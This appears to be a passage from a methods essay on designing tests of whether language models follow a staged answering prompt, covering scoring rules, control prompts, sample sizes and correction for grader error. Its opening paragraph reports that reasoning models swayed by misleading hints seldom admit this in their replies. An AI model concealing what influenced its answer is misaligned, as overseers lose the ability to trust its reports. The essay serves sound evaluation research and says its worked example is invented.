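Graders can't fully make up for a missing trace by reading the reply. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its trace in 55.4% of cases, only in its reply in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A grader who saw only the replies would therefore have found an acknowledgement in about a third of cases.

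Outside testers of a closed model can grade stage order in the reply and in any tool calls, but not in the reasoning trace. They also can't easily check whether results from the traces of open-weight models, such as those in ReasonIF, hold for Claude or GPT.

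## Designing a test of stage-order compliance

The test below uses the commuter prompt and grades only the reply. It is an illustration that nobody has run, and any number without a named source is invented.

### Questions and scores

The test uses 300 questions about recurring purchases, such as rail passes and gym memberships. Each question leaves out one fact, such as how many extra trips the commuter makes. In half of the questions, the prices are so far apart that this fact can't realistically change the advice, as with the £120 pass. The model should then go on to Answer. In the other half, the fact could change the advice, as with the £84 pass, so the model should ask for it and stop. If the missing fact mattered in every question, a model that always stopped at Ready would get a perfect compliance score without ever giving advice.

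Each reply gets five scores:

- **Completeness:** the share of required stages that appear. A reply that gives advice needs all five stages, and one that stops to ask a question needs the first four.
- **Order:** whether the stages that appear are in the right sequence.
- **No premature answer:** whether the reply avoids giving a verdict before the gate.
- **Substance:** the share of required stages that do their work. Restate must name the choice and a relevant detail, and Missing must include the deciding fact. Work must get the monthly cost right, Ready must say whether each listed fact could change the result, and Answer must make a recommendation.
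- **Accuracy:** whether the reply ends with the right advice or, where the deciding fact matters, the right question.

A reply complies if it is complete, in order and free of a premature answer. Here is how the rule treats the four sample replies to the commuter:

| Reply | Complete | In order | No premature answer | Substance | Accurate | Complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5/5 | Yes | Yes | 5/5 | Yes | Yes |
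| "Which it isn't" in Restate | 5/5 | Yes | No | 5/5 | Yes | No |
| Missing stage skipped | 4/5 | Yes | Yes | 3/5 | Yes | No |
| Labels without the work | 5/5 | Yes | Yes | 1/5 | Yes | Yes |

The last reply complies in name only, as its substance score reflects. The order score covers only the stages that appear, so that a skipped stage isn't penalised twice.

A program can find the stage labels and check their order. To detect premature answers, an LLM judge quotes the first words that recommend or reject an option, and the program checks where the quotation appears. The judge is asked for a quotation because judges are better at extracting steps than at giving an overall verdict. On a sample of replies, the tester can also change a number in the Work stage and let the model continue, to see whether the answer depends on that number.

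### Hard cases

The tester has to decide in advance what counts as a verdict. Here, the Work stage is for comparing costs, and the model may recommend or reject an option only under Answer. "Day returns cost £42 less" is therefore acceptable under Work but counts as a premature answer under Restate.

| What the reply does | Decision |
|---|---|
| Hints at a verdict in Restate ("a pass you may not need") | Complies, but the tester records the hint |
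| Gives an early verdict and later retracts it | Fails |
| Asks for the missing fact, then adds "but for now, don't buy it" | Fails |
| Wrongly says that nothing could change the answer, then answers | Complies, but loses marks for substance and accuracy |
| Answers first, then goes through all the stages and answers again | Fails |
| Uses a variant label, such as "Restating" | Complies if the variant is on a list fixed beforehand |
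| Ends partway through a stage | Fails, and the tester also counts it separately |

Graders are most likely to disagree about hints, so leaving hints out of the main score makes that score easier to reproduce. The tester can also report a stricter score that counts hints as failures. To decide whether a line contains a hint, a grader can read the line without its context and say which option the writer favours, or answer "can't tell".

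An early verdict still counts if the model later retracts it, because the user has already read it and it stays in the model's context. The reply Jo reports would fail however sound its later reasoning was, because it opens with "Short answer: Walk" before going through the stages.

A test should count unfinished replies separately because they may be unfinished for reasons unrelated to the order of stages. In McMillan's study of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.7 asked a clarifying question instead of producing code in 38 of 150 trials. McMillan reported those trials separately because there was no code to check for the required comment.

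### Seven prompts to compare

A compliance rate for the full prompt doesn't show which part of the prompt produced the behaviour, so the test gives the model the same 300 questions under seven arrangements, or arms.

| Arm | What the model receives | Compared with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | One line asking it to answer the question | – | What it does without stages |
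| Filler | The plain line and unrelated prose, as long as the full prompt | Plain | The effect of a longer prompt |
| Ungated | The five stages, without the order to stop or the ban on answering early | Filler | The effect of naming stages |
| Gated | The full commuter prompt | Ungated | The effect of the gate |
| Shuffled | The full prompt with the first three stages reversed | Gated | Obedience to the written order, as opposed to habit |
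| User message | The full prompt at the top of the user's message | Gated | The effect of its position |
| Software gate | A separate request for each stage, with checks in between | Gated | The cost of relying on the model to keep the order |

All seven arms can be compared on accuracy. The plain and filler arms have no labels to check, but a grader can record whether the model restates the question or lists unknowns without being told to.

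The filler has to be ordinary prose. When *VeriWorld* (2026) added 750 words to the prompt for a task in a simulated 3D environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 7 of 20 trials with repeated filler and in all 20 with coherent but irrelevant prose. Filler should also come before the question. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), meaningless tokens between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%, while filler before the question didn't help.

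This arm doesn't control for reply length. If the staged prompts improve accuracy, the model may simply have benefited from writing more. An extra arm could use a prompt for an unstructured explanation of about the same length.

The shuffled arm asks for Work, Missing, Restate, Ready and Answer. A model that tends to restate a question before working on it could pass the gated arm out of habit, but it would fail this one. The arm leaves Ready and Answer in place so that the gate still makes sense. Kendall's rank correlation, which *CRoS* (2026) uses to select sufficiently different orders of reasoning steps, measures how far a shuffle departs from the original:

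τ = (pairs in the original order − pairs reversed) / all pairs

Five stages form ten pairs. Reversing the first three stages flips three of those pairs and leaves seven in order, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. This is the lowest value possible when Ready stays fourth and Answer stays last.

The model must write a new reply in the shuffled order. Rearranging the lines of a finished reply would be a different experiment, because the model would have written each line with the original preceding lines in context. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of finished reasoning, and the shuffling barely affected the answers that models extracted from it.

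Moving the instructions from the system prompt to the user's message could raise or lower compliance. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models up to 160 simple writing rules in one place or the other. With 160 rules, putting them in the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no reliable difference. A result from one model is therefore weak evidence about where to put a staged instruction for another.

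In the software-gate arm, the program guarantees the order of the requests, so a perfect order score there isn't evidence that the model complied. The informative scores are those for premature answers, substance and accuracy. The checks should examine the content of each stage, as in *StateM* (2026), a system that divides an agent's work into phases and doesn't take the model's word that a phase is complete. Separate requests also give the model fewer instructions at a time, which might improve its work even without checks. A version that sends the same requests but never blocks anything would separate this effect from the effect of the gate.

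An experiment with a similar protocol shows why a tester should include several models. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a five-stage protocol on 200 diagnostic cases from traditional Chinese medicine. The model had to rule out at least half of the candidate diagnoses before it could reach a conclusion. Compared with an ordinary prompt, the protocol raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's two scores by about 0.27 each, entirely because more of its runs finished. A tester who looked only at average accuracy might have credited the stages with improving DeepSeek's diagnoses. The protocol lowered the scores of Qwen3-32B, which already finished reliably, by 0.087 and 0.112, and tests of the output format alone suggested that the format caused the loss.

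### Harder conditions

The basic test uses easy questions in the first turn of a conversation, with no other rules and a patient user. The tester then varies four things:

| Condition | Basic test | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Two prices to compare | Discounts and peak prices as well |
| Crowding | No other rules | 10 or 40 other rules |
| Conversation length | First turn | Turn 10 or turn 30 |
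| Pressure | None | "I'm in a hurry", or "Just tell me yes or no" |

Testing every combination of levels would take 54 settings. A smaller plan tests the basic setting and then changes one condition at a time, which takes seven more settings. It also includes a worst case that uses the hardest level of every condition. If compliance in the worst case is much lower than the single changes suggest, the conditions probably reinforce each other, but identifying which ones do would take more runs.

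The extra rules must be compatible with the stages. A 60-word limit would conflict with them, so it wouldn't isolate the effect of adding more rules. Eliav's results are a rough guide to how many rules to add. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of replies with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80.

To test later turns, the tester writes the earlier part of the conversation, including assistant replies that follow the stage order. This measures the effect of conversation length alone. If the model writes its own earlier replies, the result also includes the effect of any mistakes in them. That setup is closer to real use and should be tested separately.

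Pressuring the model to skip stages is a useful test only when the stages are in the system prompt. If a user asks for five stages and then demands a yes or no, a short answer may be the right response, because users can change their own instructions.

Running all seven arms on the basic questions takes 2,100 runs for each model. Testing the gated prompt in the other eight settings takes another 2,400.

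### How many runs

Suppose the gated prompt produces no violations in 100 runs. The true violation rate could still be well above zero. The highest rate v that is compatible with this result at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

(1 − v)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives v ≈ 2.95%. A shortcut is to divide three by the number of runs. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

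To show at least 99% compliance with the same confidence, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A model that complied exactly 99% of the time would pass this test only one time in 20. To have an even chance of passing, a model needs a true failure rate of about 0.23%. If the tester decides beforehand to allow one failure, the test needs 473 runs.

High rates for single stages can also conceal a low rate for a whole conversation. If each of five stages succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, then

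one compliant reply: 0.98⁵ ≈ 90%

ten compliant replies in a row: 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

The stages may well not fail independently. If the model sometimes drops the whole format and writes one line of advice, all five stages fail together. If they always fail together, 98% of replies comply. If no two stages ever fail in the same reply, 90% comply, so assuming independence gives close to the lowest possible compliance rate for a single reply.

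The range of possible compliance rates is much wider for ten-reply conversations. If 90% of replies comply, the share of conversations with no failures could be almost zero if each conversation tends to contain one failure, or 90% if the failures fill a tenth of the conversations and the rest have none. Earlier mistakes can also cause later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning, and estimates from a manual review that between 20% and 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks resembled it. The tester therefore has to measure compliance over whole replies and whole conversations instead of multiplying the rates for individual stages.

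### Repeated questions and paired comparisons

Three hundred runs provide less information if they cover only 60 questions, each asked five times. A question that tempts the model to answer early will probably do so repeatedly. If n is the number of runs, m the runs per question and r the correlation between runs of the same question, the effective number of runs is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

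With r = 0.5, the 300 runs give as much information as 300/3 = 100 independent runs. If none of them fails, r can't be estimated from the data. A cautious tester would then count only the 60 questions, which raises the upper limit on the violation rate from 1% to about 5%. The main test therefore uses 300 different questions once each. The questions should also differ in structure, because 300 versions of the rail pass question with new prices would have the same problem.

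When related questions are unavoidable, the tester can calculate clustered standard errors, which account for similar results within each group of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The clustered error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary error of 0.44. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test and can make results vary more between questions.

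Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If a model succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

(ways to choose k runs from the c successes) / (ways to choose k runs from all n)

Suppose the model complies in all ten runs of one question and in five of ten runs of another, for an average of 75%. For k = 2, the first question scores 1 and the second scores 10/45, or 0.22, so pass^2 is 61%. Squaring the average would give 56%. For k = 5, the difference is larger because the model always complies on the first question: pass^5 is 50%, while raising the average to the fifth power would give 24%.

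Current agents show the same pattern. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of single runs and succeeded on all 20 attempts for 46.89% of tasks. If every task had the same 58% chance of success and runs were independent, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time. For the commuter test, nine extra runs on each of 60 questions, 540 in total, would be enough to estimate pass^10.

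Using the same questions in every arm makes comparisons more precise. Suppose the model avoids a premature answer on 270 of the 300 questions with the gate and on 255 without it. If the arms used separate sets of questions, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. With the same questions in both arms, the tester can count those on which only one prompt succeeded. Suppose only the gated prompt succeeded on 25 questions and only the ungated one on 10. If the gate made no difference, a split of these 35 at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses to compare agents under different settings. With about this much disagreement between the arms, 300 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5.6 percentage points, and smaller differences need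 more questions.

### Correcting for grader error

The calculations so far assume that the grader is always right. Suppose instead that the judge catches 71% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant replies, and that it flags 12% of all replies. The corrected violation rate is

(observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.71 − 0.05) ≈ 10.6%

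As a check, suppose 106 of 1,000 replies contain violations. The judge would catch about 75 of them and wrongly flag about 45 of the other 894 replies, for a total of 120 flags.

These error rates are illustrative, because they combine GPT-5.4's detection rate in the planted-fault test by Singh and colleagues with the average false-alarm rate of all four judges. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms, so with its own rates, the same 12% would imply a true rate of 16.9%. A single detection rate can also mislead if it averages over faults the judge catches easily and faults it usually misses, such as swapped steps.

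The tester has to estimate both error rates from replies that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. With 300 test replies, 100 labelled violations and 100 labelled compliant replies, the interval around the 10.6% estimate runs from about 1% to 19%. With the same labels, even an unlimited number of test replies would leave a margin of about 6.5 percentage points either way. More labels would narrow the interval, and in this example the best division is about four compliant replies for every violation, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate.

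Each arm needs its own labelled sample, because a judge used to the normal order might raise more false alarms on shuffled stages. If its true false-alarm rate there were 10%, an observed violation rate of 12% would imply a true rate of 3.3%, but a tester who reused the 5% figure would report 10.6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a shared calibration can produce severe bias when the judge is weak. The correction divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so errors grow when the two rates are close.

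Correcting for the judge's error rates is of little use when testing a claim of 99% compliance. A judge with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 15 of 300 compliant replies, so a person has to read every flagged reply. If the judge catches only 71% of violations, the tester needs 421 replies with no confirmed violation, instead of the 299 needed if it caught them all.

### Fixing the rules before the runs

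Before running the test, the tester should write down the prompts, model versions, scoring rules, number of runs and how unfinished replies will be handled. A tester who chooses the scoring rule after reading the replies can favor the preferred result, even unintentionally. The plan should also name one main comparison, such as premature answers in the gated and ungated arms, because testing many pairs of arms is likely to turn up a difference by chance.

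The rules still need a trial on questions that the main test won't use. Jo's first scorer for the car wash question looked for the words "walk" and "drive". It classified every reply that discussed both as ambiguous, and all the prompts scored zero. Jo was right to write a new scorer after seeing this, but a pilot would have exposed the problem before the main runs.

The pilot can also check the whole procedure on cases with a known result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference. This check comes from an earlier method that also included cases with a known effect. For the commuter test, the tester could run the gated prompt twice and treat the two sets of replies as separate arms. If repeated trials often showed a difference, the error bars would be too narrow. The tester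 could also add replies with planted violations to check whether the analysis can detect real ones.

Testers can still report unexpected patterns if they label them as found afterwards, as McMillan did with the decline in compliance within sessions. Adding a new arm later is riskier because the service might have changed in the meantime, as Jo acknowledged after adding a sixth prompt to the car wash study about six days after the others. Running all the arms over the same days, in random order, prevents such a change from looking like an effect of the prompt.
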